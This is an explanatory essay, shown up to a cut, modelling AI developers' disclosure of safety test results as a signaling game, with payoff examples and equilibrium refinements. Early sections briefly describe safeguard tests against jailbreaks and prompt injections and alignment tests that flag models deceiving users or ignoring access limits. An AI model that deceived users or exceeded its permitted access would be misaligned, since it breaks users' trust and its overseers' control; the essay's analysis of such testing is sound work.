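# Confidentiality and pooling in AI developers' published safety test results

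## What does it mean for developers to pool?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities and behavior, then decide how much of the results to publish. They know far more about what the tests found than their customers, investors or regulators do, and they have reasons to keep some results confidential. Economists have studied such situations as signaling games since the 1970s. In one possible outcome, called a pooling equilibrium, good and bad performers act alike, so onlookers learn nothing from watching them. The question for AI is whether developers' dislike of disclosure makes those with weak safety records indistinguishable from those with strong ones.

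### Safety tests and where the results appear

Dangerous-capability tests measure how much a model could help someone who intends harm, or how much damage it could do by itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes several of these tests. The model scored 0.58 on a virology exam with images, while human experts averaged 0.221. In a separate exercise, specialists in biological and chemical defense worked out attack scenarios with the model and rated how much it helped.

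Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections hold up against attacks. The usual attacks are jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions planted in a web page or file that the model reads. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted planted instructions 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%.

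Alignment tests check whether a model misbehaves without being asked to, such as by deceiving users or ignoring limits on what it may access or change. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers run most of these tests themselves, as Anthropic says it did for its own card. Outside evaluators run some of the rest, often under tight limits. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often can only query a model and read its answers, know little about how the developer built it, and have days rather than weeks to test it. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

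Safety test results appear in several kinds of publication. A system card, also called a model card, accompanies a new model and describes its capabilities and safety tests. A risk report is broader. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers the whole company, including models that it runs only internally and the security around them. Google DeepMind has also published a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro under its own safety framework. Outside evaluators publish too, including METR (2026), which reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that deals with AI systems automating research. METR read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tries to mark where its conclusions rest on evidence the public cannot see.

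Governments receive some results in confidence. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a graded system in which details of training would go only to governments, while safety test results would also go to other developers and independent experts. OpenAI announced that it would work with government agencies and selected safety organizations to test Astra. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a company that has shared information with a government may not be free to publish it on its own. Whether two developers pool therefore depends on who is reading, since they may look the same to a customer and quite different to an official who has seen both files.

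### The game

A signaling game has two players, a sender and a receiver. As Sobel (2007) explains in *Signaling Games*, the sender learns its type, which is the relevant private fact, and chooses a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the type, and then acts. Here the sender is a developer, its type is its true safety record, and the signal is an observable act such as publishing a test report. The receiver is anyone who judges the developer by what it publishes, such as a customer deciding whether to sign a contract or a regulator deciding whether to open an inquiry.

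A developer may not fully know its own record, but the game requires only that it know more than its readers do. Anthropic classed one of its manipulation tests as inconclusive, partly because the test no longer seemed able to tell strong models apart. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

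A belief is the probability that a reader puts on each type. Suppose a reader starts out thinking a developer strong with probability p. Strong developers publish a report with probability x and weak developers with probability y. On seeing a report, the reader should revise by Bayes' rule:

probability that the developer is strong = px / (px + (1 − p)y)

If a reader initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be strong or weak, and nine in ten strong developers publish but only three in ten weak ones do, seeing a report raises the reader's belief that the developer is strong from 50% to 75%. If strong and weak developers publish equally often, x equals y, the formula returns p, and the reader learns nothing from the report about whether the developer is strong.

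A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs that meets two conditions. Each player does as well as it can, given its beliefs and what the others do, and the beliefs follow from the players' behavior by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. The rule does not apply to acts that nobody takes in equilibrium, because the formula then divides zero by zero. Readers may therefore believe anything about such an act, and the equilibrium can depend on what they believe.

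Suppose a strong developer and a weak one are competing for similar contracts, and readers cannot at first tell which is which. A contract brings in $10 million for a developer that readers believe is strong, $4 million for one they believe is weak, and $7 million for one they think is equally likely to be either. A convincing report costs the strong developer $2 million and the weak one $8 million, because the weak one has to repair its model first.

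In a separating equilibrium, readers correctly take a report as proof of strength and silence as proof of weakness. The strong developer publishes and nets $8 million, twice what it would get by staying silent. The weak developer stays silent and gets $4 million, since publishing would leave it only $2 million.

The same figures also support a pooling equilibrium. Suppose readers would draw no conclusion from a report if one appeared. Each developer then earns $7 million by staying silent, while publishing would leave the strong one with $5 million and the weak one with a loss. Neither publishes, so readers never see evidence that a report is informative. Their belief is hard to defend here, because no weak developer could gain by spending $8 million on a report. Game theorists have devised refinements for cases like this one, which are rules that discard equilibria resting on implausible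 beliefs about unexpected acts.

### Three things called a signal

The report in that example works as a signal because it is expensive, and more expensive for the weak developer. Michael Spence introduced this kind of signal to economics in 1973 with a model of workers who get an education to show employers their ability. But people also use the word "signal" for acts that work differently. Sobel opens with a doctor's framed diploma, a celebrity's endorsement of a cosmetic and a telephone message from an old friend. The endorsement costs somebody money, and is presumably easier to get for a good product. The doctor can choose which diplomas to hang, but a reader can assume that those on the wall are genuine. The message costs almost nothing, and the friend can say anything in it.

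Sobel's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2007) formally distinguish three kinds of communication. In Spence's model, the sender's payoff depends directly on the message it sends. With verifiable information, the sender's type limits which messages it can send. With cheap talk, any type can send any message, and the message affects the sender's payoff only through the receiver's response. Cheap talk can still carry information when different types want different responses, but Sobel notes that this condition rules out informative cheap talk about quality, because every seller wants buyers to think its goods are good. By the same logic, a bare statement that a model is safe should persuade nobody, since a weak developer would make it too. But if results are verifiable and the developer with the best ones publishes them, the next best has reason to follow, and so on until readers assume that any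 developer that stays silent has the worst results. Economists call this unraveling.

Real disclosures mix these kinds. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a share offering in which a firm's officers present an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast and an impressive demonstration of new technology. A safety report is a similar mix, and Anthropic's September 2026 card has counterparts to all three.

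Some of the work behind that card was plainly costly. Anthropic paired five PhD-level biologists with specialists in using language models, gave them 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease, and had independent experts grade the plans. But cost alone does not make this a signal in Spence's sense, because such a trial costs about as much to run on a bad model as on a good one. A good result would cost a weak developer more if it had to delay a release and repair the model to get one.

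The card also contains scores, which someone with the same test and the same model could check, though few people could do so in practice. Several of the biology scores came from an earlier version of the model that lacked the usual safeguards and is unavailable to ordinary customers. Still, somebody can discover that a score is wrong. OpenAI revised the Astra card's figures on a medical test 19 days after publication because it found that it had set up the earlier runs incorrectly.

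Safety reports also contain judgements, such as Anthropic's view that its protections make catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "low, but still not negligible". Writing that sentence takes no effort, and a reader who has only the card cannot refute it. This part of the report comes closest to cheap talk, although the penalties for misreporting that Kolt and colleagues recommend would discourage knowingly false judgements. The signaling model that fits a safety report therefore depends on which part of the report a reader relies on.

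### Pooled silence and pooled publication

Developers can become indistinguishable by saying nothing or by publishing reports that look alike. A wish for confidentiality affects these two outcomes differently.

Suppose the weak developer in the earlier example can now choose tests that it is sure to pass, so that a presentable report costs it $2 million, the same as its rival. Suppose also that readers treat silence as a bad sign. Each developer nets $5 million by publishing and would net $4 million by staying silent, so both publish. In this outcome, called pooled publication, readers see two similar reports and are back to even odds on which developer is weak.

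Suppose each developer also has a confidentiality cost, k, of $2 million, which is everything it loses by publishing apart from the expense of testing. Publishing would then leave each developer only $3 million, so either would rather stay silent and take the $4 million, and pooled publication can no longer be sustained. Pooled silence can be, because each developer earns $7 million when both stay silent, and one that published alone would earn at most $6 million, even if every reader took it for strong. In this example, the confidentiality cost makes pooled publication harder to sustain and pooled silence easier.

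Both silence and look-alike publication have precedents. In April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although a spokesperson said the company had tested the model beforehand. When the card appeared, another Fortune article compared it with Meta's card for Llama 4, which was similar in length and detail and which AI safety experts also criticized. These episodes do not establish pooling, which requires that developers with different records made the same choice and that outsiders did not know those records. Pooling can also be partial, with some developers, perhaps those with the best results, revealing their records while the rest act alike.

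### Why developers want confidentiality

The most familiar confidentiality cost is the loss of trade secrets. An account of how a company tested a model can reveal how it built the model, and deeper access reveals more. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator could work out architectural details from the probabilities a model assigns to possible outputs. A competitor who learns such details profits from them at the developer's expense. This financial cost is close to flat, meaning that it is about the same for strong and weak developers and doesn't depend on what readers conclude about their safety.

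Publishing some details, such as how to get past a safety filter, would help attackers. This harm does not depend on what anyone thinks of the developer either, though much of it falls on the public rather than the company. It is probably greater for developers with weaker safeguards, because they have more weaknesses to reveal.

Legal exposure combines the two routes. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a study of how much AI companies disclose, customers harmed by the risks a developer reports could sue it. Damages are a monetary cost, but their size depends on what a court concludes from the report, and a weak developer faces more risk. Kolt and colleagues add that a legal duty to disclose may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

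Bad headlines harm a developer only by changing what people believe about it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew on Anthropic's own risk report. Disclosure can also invite further questions. After Anthropic answered an inquiry about security incidents, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, called what the company had disclosed "troubling on its own terms" and pressed it about an incident that had gone undetected for roughly three months. Silence can also damage a company's reputation, if readers think worse of it for publishing nothing. Kolt and colleagues note that a developer may hesitate to report unless its competitors expose themselves in the same way.

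A report may also alert rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can publish proof of a dangerous capability. It separates the expense of reporting, such as outside validation and the removal of sensitive details, from the loss if a competitor infers that the laboratory is ahead and speeds up its own research. That loss depends on the competitor's beliefs about the laboratory's technical progress rather than its safety, and in the model it is larger for the more advanced laboratory.

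Finally, managers and engineers may dislike having strangers go through their work, even if it costs the company no money and regardless of what the strangers conclude. The simplest models treat this dislike as a fixed penalty.

Outsiders can rarely tell which of these reasons explains a gap in a report. Anthropic gives two grounds for removing text from its report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6: the text would increase the risk of misuse, or it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Embarrassment is not a listed ground, but most readers have to trust that Anthropic removed nothing for that reason, because only a few outside reviewers see the full text.

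## When does Spence's model predict pooling?

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), the oldest economic model of signaling, counts psychic costs as well as money and time among the costs of getting an education. A dislike of having strangers go through one's work is a psychic cost, so the model can include this confidentiality cost with little change. It gives fairly exact conditions under which that cost leads developers to pool.

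### Workers and diplomas

An employer in Spence's model cannot tell how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them. In Spence's main example, some workers produce goods worth 1 and others produce goods worth 2, and the employer pays each worker what it expects that worker to produce. Education adds nothing to productivity, but y units of it cost a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2.

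If the employer believes that workers with at least y* units of education are more productive and all others are less productive, workers have no reason to choose any amount except zero or y*. After subtracting the cost of education, a less productive worker gets 1 with no education and 2 − y* with y* units, and so chooses none if y* is above 1. A more productive worker gets 2 − y*/2 with y* units, which is better than 1 if y* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, and the employer's experience confirms its beliefs.

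Spence described a loop in which the employer's beliefs determine wages, wages determine how much education people get, and the performance of new employees confirms or upsets the beliefs. An equilibrium is a set of beliefs that the loop leaves unchanged, and some equilibria are pooling. Let q be the share of less productive workers. If the employer pays uneducated workers the average, 2 − q, and would pay 2 only to someone with more than 2q units of education, nobody gets an education. The employer may be quite wrong about what an educated applicant would be like, but the belief persists because no such applicant ever appears.

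Everyone may also get the same positive amount of education, y*. This happens if the employer treats anyone below y* as less productive and anyone at y* as average, provided that y* is less than 1 − q. The employer then learns nothing from the qualification, but workers still get it because they would lose more in wages without it than they would save on education. Spence noted that this outcome is possible even if education costs everybody the same.

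Separation requires that education cost the more productive workers less, a condition now known as single crossing. *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games* (Cho and Sobel, 1990) gives a general version. If a lower type likes a larger signal and the response to it at least as much as a smaller signal and its response, then every higher type strictly prefers the larger signal and its response. On a graph of signals against rewards, a curve can be drawn through combinations that one type likes equally well, and it crosses the corresponding curve for another type only once.

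Single crossing does not guarantee separation. In Spence's example, workers do not separate if education comes only in blocks of one or three units, because one unit does not distinguish the more productive workers and three units cost them more than they gain.

### A testing programme as the signal

In the AI version of the model, the signal is the extent, e, of a testing and reporting programme. Readers can see how extensive the programme is but cannot check its results. Verifiable results call for a different model. Each unit of e costs a strong developer 1 and a weak developer 2. The weak developer pays more because it has to make repairs before it can present the programme as complete.

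Being thought strong for certain is worth V = 10, and a developer that readers think strong with probability μ gets 10μ. The share of strong developers is λ, which is also the probability that readers start with. Any developer that publishes anything pays a flat confidentiality cost, k. The numbers are an illustration and do not estimate anything about real companies. The payoffs are:

strong developer that publishes: 10μ − e − k

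weak developer that publishes: 10μ − 2e − k

any developer that stays silent: 10μ

Single crossing still holds because k is the same for both developers. Extending the programme costs a weak developer twice as much as a strong one, however much both dislike publishing.

When k is zero, a developer that stays silent in a separating equilibrium is identified as weak and earns nothing. A weak developer that imitated a strong one would get 10 − 2e, so a programme of e = 5 is just enough to deter it. The strong developer then nets 5. Larger programmes, up to e = 10, would also separate the two but would waste the strong developer's money.

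Now let k be 4. Imitation is worth 10 − 4 − 2e to the weak developer, so a programme of 3 deters it. The strong developer then nets 10 − 4 − 3 = 3. In general, the smallest programme that deters imitation and the strong developer's net gain both equal (V − k)/2. Separation therefore remains possible until k reaches 10, when a developer would not publish even if doing so guaranteed that it would be thought strong.

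The confidentiality cost replaces some of the testing needed to deter imitators, but it is a less efficient deterrent. Testing costs the weak developer twice as much as the strong one, whereas each unit of k costs both developers 1. With k = 4, the strong developer bears a total cost of 7 to send a signal that would otherwise cost it 5. The published report is smaller but just as convincing. In this model, therefore, a fall in the length or detail of published reports is not a sign that developers have begun to pool.

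The model fits AI companies imperfectly. Spence confined it to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals, and warned that markets such as those for consumer durables probably work differently. The leading AI developers are few and publish repeatedly, so they can build such a reputation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure rival states about its use of powerful AI, notes that formal models of costly signals assume the sender's type stays the same. But governments change their officials and aims, so a signal that would be credible if the type were fixed may fail. A developer's safety record can similarly change with its next model. Spence's model probably suits a single release better than a company's whole history.

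### When can silence last?

If every developer stays silent, readers learn nothing and each developer gets 10λ. This silence is an equilibrium if readers would draw no conclusion from a report, as in the earlier contract example. Whether a confidentiality cost makes pooled silence more likely depends on what readers could reasonably infer from an unexpected report.

Economists worked on this problem throughout the 1980s, when, as Sobel recounts, they identified conditions that pick out a single outcome in the leading models. In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed the most widely used rule, the intuitive criterion, in 1987. Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, sets it out in two steps:

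1. Take an act that nobody performs in the equilibrium, and find the types that could gain from it if readers drew the most flattering conclusion possible.
2. Suppose readers believe that only those types would perform it. If one of them would then gain even from the least flattering belief still open to readers, discard the equilibrium.

If λ = 0.5 and k = 0, every developer gets 5 by staying silent. Suppose one unexpectedly publishes a programme of e = 3. A weak developer would get only 10 − 6 = 4 from this even if readers were sure it was strong, so it would do better to stay silent. A strong developer could get 7. Readers should therefore conclude that the report comes from a strong developer. That gives strong developers a reason to publish, so developers no longer all stay silent.

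The confidentiality cost changes this calculation. For a report to break the silence, it has to be too expensive for the weak developer and still worthwhile for the strong one:

weak developer stays away: 10 − k − 2e < 10λ

strong developer gains: 10 − k − e > 10λ

The extent of the programme must therefore lie between ½[(1 − λ)V − k] and (1 − λ)V − k. Such a programme exists only if k is less than (1 − λ)V, so pooled silence survives the intuitive criterion when k is at least (1 − λ)V.

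A strong developer gains (1 − λ)V when readers stop treating it as average and become certain that it is strong. If half of developers are strong, the gain is 5, so k must be at least 5 to keep strong developers silent. If nine in ten are strong, a k of 1 is enough, because a strong developer already gets 9 of the possible 10 without publishing anything. In Spence's model, then, the better readers think of an industry, the less its developers need to dislike disclosure to stay silent. This holds even if readers' good opinion is mistaken, because λ is the share of developers they believe are strong.

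When k is between (1 − λ)V and V, the same developers with the same costs may either all stay silent or separate, depending on how readers interpret silence. Suppose λ = 0.5 and k = 6. If readers take silence as proof of weakness, a strong developer can separate itself with a programme of 2 and net 2. If they take silence as normal, everyone stays silent and gets 5.

Readers may also interpret silence differently for different groups of developers. Spence showed that men and women with identical abilities and costs could end up in different equilibria, because an employer who can see an applicant's sex may interpret education differently for each. In one of his cases, the more productive men get an education while no women do. Similarly, readers might regard silence as damning in a large, established AI company but as normal in a start-up. A strong start-up would then have less reason to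 publish than an equally strong established company with the same k, and its silence would give readers no reason to change their view.

The intuitive criterion has least force when readers already expect an occasional report. Rasmusen (2005), in *Signalling*, a textbook chapter on Spence's model, adds a one-in-a-thousand chance that a worker receives free education regardless of ability. If workers otherwise get no education, an employer who meets an educated applicant can apply Bayes' rule and finds that the applicant is no more likely than anyone else to have high ability. Pooling therefore survives without any odd beliefs. Similarly, if a few AI developers, strong and weak alike, published for their own reasons, such as a founder's taste for openness, readers could reasonably think no better of a developer for publishing. But this argument covers only reports like the ones those few publish,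 and a strong developer could still try a larger one.

### Reports that look alike

Confidentiality costs can stop weak developers from joining pooled publication. Suppose every developer publishes a programme of the same extent, e, and readers take silence as proof of weakness. A weak developer gets 10λ − k − 2e by publishing and nothing by staying silent. With λ = 0.5 and no confidentiality cost (k = 0), it will match programmes of up to 2.5. At k = 4 the limit falls to 0.5, and at k = 5 it will not match any programme, however small. Strong developers also pay k, but weak ones drop out first because the programme costs them more.

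Pooled publication also depends on the stigma attached to silence. Rasmusen removes the equivalent stigma in the education model by supposing that one worker in a thousand, regardless of ability, cannot get an education. Employers then have no reason to think worse of an uneducated applicant, so nobody needs to get the useless qualification. Similarly, if contracts or security obligations kept a few developers, both strong and weak, from publishing, silence would not count against a developer, and there would be no reason to publish look-alike reports.

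Even without such exceptions, the standard refinements discard most equilibria of this sort. The usual one is D1, which derives from the "divine equilibrium" that Banks and Sobel (1987) introduced in *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games*. The intuitive criterion excludes a type only if that type could not gain from an act under any belief. Under D1, readers should also put no weight on a type if every response that would make it at least willing to deviate would make another type strictly better off.

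Suppose that λ = 0.5, k = 0 and all developers publish a programme of 2, which gives a strong developer a payoff of 3 and a weak one a payoff of 1. One developer then publishes 2.1. A weak developer would gain from this if readers put the probability that it was strong above 52%, and a strong one would gain if they put it above 51%. The difference is small, but it means that a strong developer would gain under every belief that would benefit a weak one, and under some others. Under D1, readers therefore attribute the extra 0.1 to a strong developer. A strong developer would then get 7.9 instead of 3 by publishing 2.1, so the pool breaks up.

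The intuitive criterion also rules out this pooling equilibrium, but the strong developer must run a programme larger than 4.5 to separate itself. A weak developer could profit from any smaller programme if readers thought the developer was strong. Adding a flat cost k does not change either calculation, because both developers bear it whether they publish a larger report or a smaller one.

For pooled silence, D1 and the intuitive criterion give the same threshold. If k is at least (1 − λ)V, no belief would make publishing worthwhile for anyone, so D1 does not restrict readers' beliefs.

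### Tests with a ceiling

A strong developer can escape pooled publication only if it can do visibly more. Cho and Sobel prove that, under single crossing and some conditions on how senders and receivers rank outcomes, the D1 refinement allows pooling only at the largest signal available. If sufficiently costly signals exist, only separating equilibria survive.

Once most models score near the maximum on an AI test, further effort no longer shows in the results, as may have happened with the manipulation test that Anthropic classed as inconclusive. Suppose that readers cannot tell a programme larger than 2 from a programme of 2. Separation at k = 0 would need a programme of 5, so it is impossible. With λ = 0.5, all developers publish a programme of 2. Strong developers net 3 and weak developers net 1, and no strong developer can set itself apart by publishing more.

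A ceiling can start to prevent separation even if the test doesn't change. In one of Rasmusen's examples, the largest possible amount of education costs a less able worker 4. Less able workers produce 2 and more able ones 5.5, so imitation would leave a less able worker with 1.5, less than the 2 earned without it. Rasmusen then raises the output of the more able to 12. Imitation would now leave a less able worker with 8, so separation becomes impossible. In the AI example, separation without a confidentiality cost requires a ceiling of at least V/2. That minimum rises as contracts and investments that depend on a good safety reputation grow, so a test that once distinguished developers may stop doing so.

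Raising the confidentiality cost, k, can separate strong developers from weak ones. Suppose k rises from zero to 2, with the ceiling still at 2 and λ at 0.5. If all the weak developers published, each would lose 1, so some drop out. The result is partial pooling, in which every strong developer and two-thirds of the weak ones publish, and readers who see a report believe there is a 60% chance that its developer is strong. At k = 6, a weak developer would gain nothing by publishing even if readers were certain it was strong. All the weak developers can then stay silent while the strong ones publish and net 2.

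So the dislike of disclosure can restore information that a saturated test has lost. But at k = 6, an equilibrium in which no one publishes also survives the intuitive criterion and D1, so the same dislike may just as well stop everyone from publishing.

Coarse reporting can also cause pooling. If developers can issue only a brief summary with e = 4 or a full audit with e = 12, weak developers will copy the summary, and strong developers won't pay for the audit because it costs more than it earns them. The same problem arises in Spence's model when education comes only in fixed blocks. Zeng discusses Cho and Sobel's two-type example, in which a worker can choose only between no education and a single fixed amount. In that example, a separating equilibrium, a pooling equilibrium and a mixture of the two all survive D1.

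### When the confidentiality cost is unequal or hidden

Some confidentiality costs fall mainly on developers with good records. For example, a company with an unusually effective safeguard may have more worth copying. In the extreme case, only strong developers bear k. Weak developers bear only the cost of the programme, so deterring them requires e = 5 regardless of k. The strong developer nets 5 − k, so separation fails once k exceeds 5, which is half the limit for a flat cost.

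Silence also becomes easier to sustain. A report that breaks it must still be too large for weak developers to gain by copying, but strong developers now have less left over to cover its cost. The threshold under the intuitive criterion falls from (1 − λ)V to (1 − λ)V/2, which is 2.5 when λ = 0.5 and 0.5 when λ = 0.9. This happens because single crossing partly fails. A report of extent e costs the strong developer e + k and the weak one 2e, so any report smaller than k costs the weak developer less.

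If only weak developers bear k, the effect is the opposite. With k = 4, a programme of 3 deters imitation and the strong developer nets 7. With k = 10, even the smallest report deters imitation. Pooling on silence fails the intuitive criterion at every level of k. Legal exposure and the risk of revealing exploitable weaknesses probably fall more heavily on weak developers, so these costs may be large and still help readers tell developers apart. Costs that arise from readers' beliefs need separate treatment because they change with the equilibrium.

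Outsiders may also not know a given developer's confidentiality cost, k. Suppose again that λ = 0.5, and that k is 0 for half of the strong developers and half of the weak ones, and 8 for the rest. In one equilibrium, only the strong developers with no confidentiality cost publish. One in three of the silent developers is then strong, so each silent developer receives 3.3. A programme of 3.3 is enough to deter weak developers from publishing, and those who publish net 6.7. A strong developer with k = 8 would lose money by publishing, so it stays silent and receives 3.3.

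This is partial pooling, and both the intuitive criterion and D1 allow it. Weak developers benefit from the silence of the secretive strong ones, because they would get nothing if readers could be sure that every strong developer was willing to publish. That silence also makes staying silent more attractive to other strong developers. One with a k of 4 would net only 2.7 by publishing, so it would stay silent too. If every developer had a k of 4 and readers knew it, the same developer could separate itself by publishing and would net 3, compared with nothing if it stayed silent.

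The hidden variation therefore produces silence at some levels of k where silence need not occur if everyone's costs are known. Spence anticipated part of this when he wrote that random variation in signaling costs would keep employers from telling applicants apart perfectly. In *Imperfect Signaling and the Local Credibility Test*, Cai, Riley and Ye (2006) treat the general case, in which the sender's cost is only imperfectly correlated with the sender's value to the receiver. Their test is somewhat stricter than the intuitive criterion and considers deviations by groups of similar types instead of a single type. They designed it partly to avoid selecting separation where it makes little sense.

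### Do the refinements discard pooling too readily?

The threshold (1 − λ)V depends on the intuitive criterion. Cho and Kreps, who proposed the criterion, admitted that it "is not completely intuitive". Their paper discusses an objection from the economist Joseph Stiglitz that is directly relevant to industries in which most developers are strong.

Let λ be 0.9 and k zero, so that pooled silence is worth 9 to every developer. The intuitive criterion rules out this outcome because a strong developer could publish a programme of 0.75 and get 9.25 if readers thought it strong, while a weak developer could get at most 8.5. But if strong developers publish, readers should conclude that the silent ones are weak, and the silent ones will get nothing. A weak developer would then rather publish too and get 8.5. Once both types publish, readers have no reason to put the chance that a publishing developer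 is strong above 90%. The strong developer then gets 8.25, less than the 9 it got under pooled silence, so its original reason for publishing no longer holds.

Zeng traces the trouble to an inconsistency in the criterion, which changes what readers believe about the unexpected report but holds fixed what they believe about silence. As a result, its prediction barely depends on how common weak developers are. Even if only one developer in a thousand were weak, the criterion would select separation with a programme of 5, and strong developers would get a payoff of 5 instead of the 9.99 they would have got from silence. With no weak developers, nobody would need to publish. D1 is open to the same objection.

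*Belief-based refinements in signalling games* (Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, 1993) proposed an alternative called undefeated equilibrium. Under this rule, readers must interpret an unexpected act as part of some other complete equilibrium, with consistent beliefs about every act. *Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry* (Schmidt and Buell, 2014) gives a simpler version, which discards an equilibrium if another one leaves every type of sender better off.

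In the AI example, weak developers always prefer pooled silence to separation, so the outcome depends on strong developers, who get λV from silence and (V − k)/2 from separation. Silence is at least as good for them when k ≥ (1 − 2λ)V, which is a lower threshold than the intuitive criterion gives.

| Share of developers that readers think strong (λ) | Lowest k at which pooled silence survives the intuitive criterion | Lowest k at which pooled silence is undefeated |
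|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

When at least half of developers are strong, pooled silence is undefeated even if nobody minds publishing, and strong developers strictly prefer it if k is positive. Spence's paper contains an early version of this result, showing that the more productive workers can gain from signaling only if the share of less productive workers exceeds the ratio of the two groups' unit costs. That ratio is one half both in Spence's example and in this one. Zeng's own criterion, "persuasiveness", selects the equilibrium that is best for the highest type in a broad class of games that includes Spence's, and it also favors silence here when λ is at least 0.5.

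Undefeated equilibrium favors pooled silence over pooled publication, because silence gives each developer 10λ, while publication gives it 10λ minus the cost of its report. It disagrees with D1 most sharply when tests have a ceiling. With a ceiling of 2, λ = 0.5 and k = 0, D1 selects identical reports that leave strong developers with 3 and weak ones with 1. Undefeated equilibrium rejects those reports and selects silence, which gives each developer 5. Whether a saturated test leads to identical reports or to none therefore depends partly on which refinement better describes how readers think.

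Some papers support the older refinements. Eső and Schummer (2009), in *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria*, ask which equilibria are vulnerable to a deviation that readers could attribute to a particular set of types, those who would gain from it whichever of them readers believed had sent it. In games like Spence's, only the least-cost separating equilibrium is not vulnerable, which gives some independent support to D1. *Justified Communication Equilibrium* develops another refinement, and every equilibrium that satisfies it also satisfies the intuitive criterion.

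Schmidt and Buell tested the two refinements against each other in a laboratory experiment. Their 228 participants took turns as a firm deciding how many stores to open and as an investor trying to infer the firm's prospects from that decision. In each of six scenarios, the two refinements predicted different choices by the firm. Undefeated equilibrium predicted 63.5% of the choices, compared with the one-third expected by chance. The intuitive criterion predicted between 17% and 29%, depending on the scenario. Earlier experiments had found some support for the intuitive criterion but had not tested it against undefeated equilibrium.

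The result favors pooling under fairly particular conditions. In the scenarios, 60% to 70% of firms had good prospects, and both kinds of firm stood to earn more by pooling than by separating. The closest parallel is an AI industry that readers already regard as mostly safe. If readers think most developers are weak, a strong developer has more to gain by standing out. Both refinements then predict that it will publish if k is small enough.

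## What if published results can be verified?

Readers in Spence's model can see how large a testing programme is but cannot check what it found. Some real safety results, however, can be checked. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, contrasts a diamond's weight, which a third party can easily confirm after the sale, with a claim that a product will make the buyer happy, which is much harder to confirm. A test score that outsiders can check is like the diamond's weight, because the developer may withhold it but cannot safely publish a false one.

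Verified scores distinguish developers, so those with different scores cannot pool by publishing matching reports unless they can choose which tests to report. Without that choice, a weak developer can hide only by publishing nothing. Single crossing is also no longer needed to separate strong developers from weak ones, because a weak developer cannot obtain a strong developer's score even if publishing costs everyone the same.

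In the earlier two-type example, where λ is the share of strong developers, each developer gets 10λ if everyone stays silent. A strong developer that publishes a verified result gets 10 − k for certain, so it publishes whenever k is below 10(1 − λ). The intuitive criterion gave the same threshold, but here no refinement is needed because readers cannot misinterpret the result. With k = 4, a strong developer nets 6 when it separates itself, twice what it got in Spence's model, because it no longer needs a large programme to deter imitators.

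### How silence unravels

Suppose, for illustration, that developers' scores on a safety test are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score and can publish it at no cost. Readers value each developer at the score they expect it to have.

If nobody published, readers would value every developer at 50. Every developer with a score above 50 would then gain by publishing, and one with a score of 80 would gain 30. Once they all publish, only developers below 50 are silent, and readers value those at 25. Developers between 25 and 50 then have a reason to publish, which lowers the value readers give to the remaining silent developers to 12.5, and so on. The process ends only when readers treat silence as a score of 0. It need not take any time, since readers can work through all the steps before the first report appears.

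Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, used examples from labor markets to show that certification "unravels from the top down". People of above-average quality do badly when everyone receives the average price, so they get certified, which lowers the average for those who remain uncertified.

Grossman showed that vague statements unravel too. Suppose a box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside and cannot lie. If the seller says there are at least six, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Similarly, if a developer reported only that its model fell below some danger threshold, fully rational readers would assume it fell just below.

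The proof starts by supposing that a good seller and a bad one give the same description. Buyers would then pay both a price between what the two products are worth. The good seller would do better by proving its quality, so in equilibrium sellers of different quality cannot give the same description. Grossman's buyers can reach this conclusion without any experience of the seller, whereas Spence's employers learn from the people they hire. Unraveling could therefore apply to a new AI model from a company with no track record.

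*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models the argument as a game between a salesman and a buyer. The salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. In one equilibrium, the buyer ignores everything the salesman says, so the salesman says nothing useful. Milgrom excludes it by requiring the buyer to respond sensibly to any possible report. In every remaining equilibrium, the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase because the buyer assumes that anything withheld is bad, an attitude Milgrom called "extreme skepticism".

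Milgrom also pointed out that the result makes the strong assumption that the buyer can detect when the salesman is holding something back. This amounts to verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know." Readers of an AI safety report can seldom do that, so developers can report selectively.

A noisy test might also interfere with unraveling. *Separating Equilibria with Imperfect Certification* disputes a claim it attributes to an earlier paper by De and Nabar, that full separation is impossible when certification makes mistakes. It finds a separating equilibrium once the model includes the buyers' decision whether to buy. Errors in AI safety tests therefore do not by themselves guarantee that developers will pool.

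### When publishing has a cost

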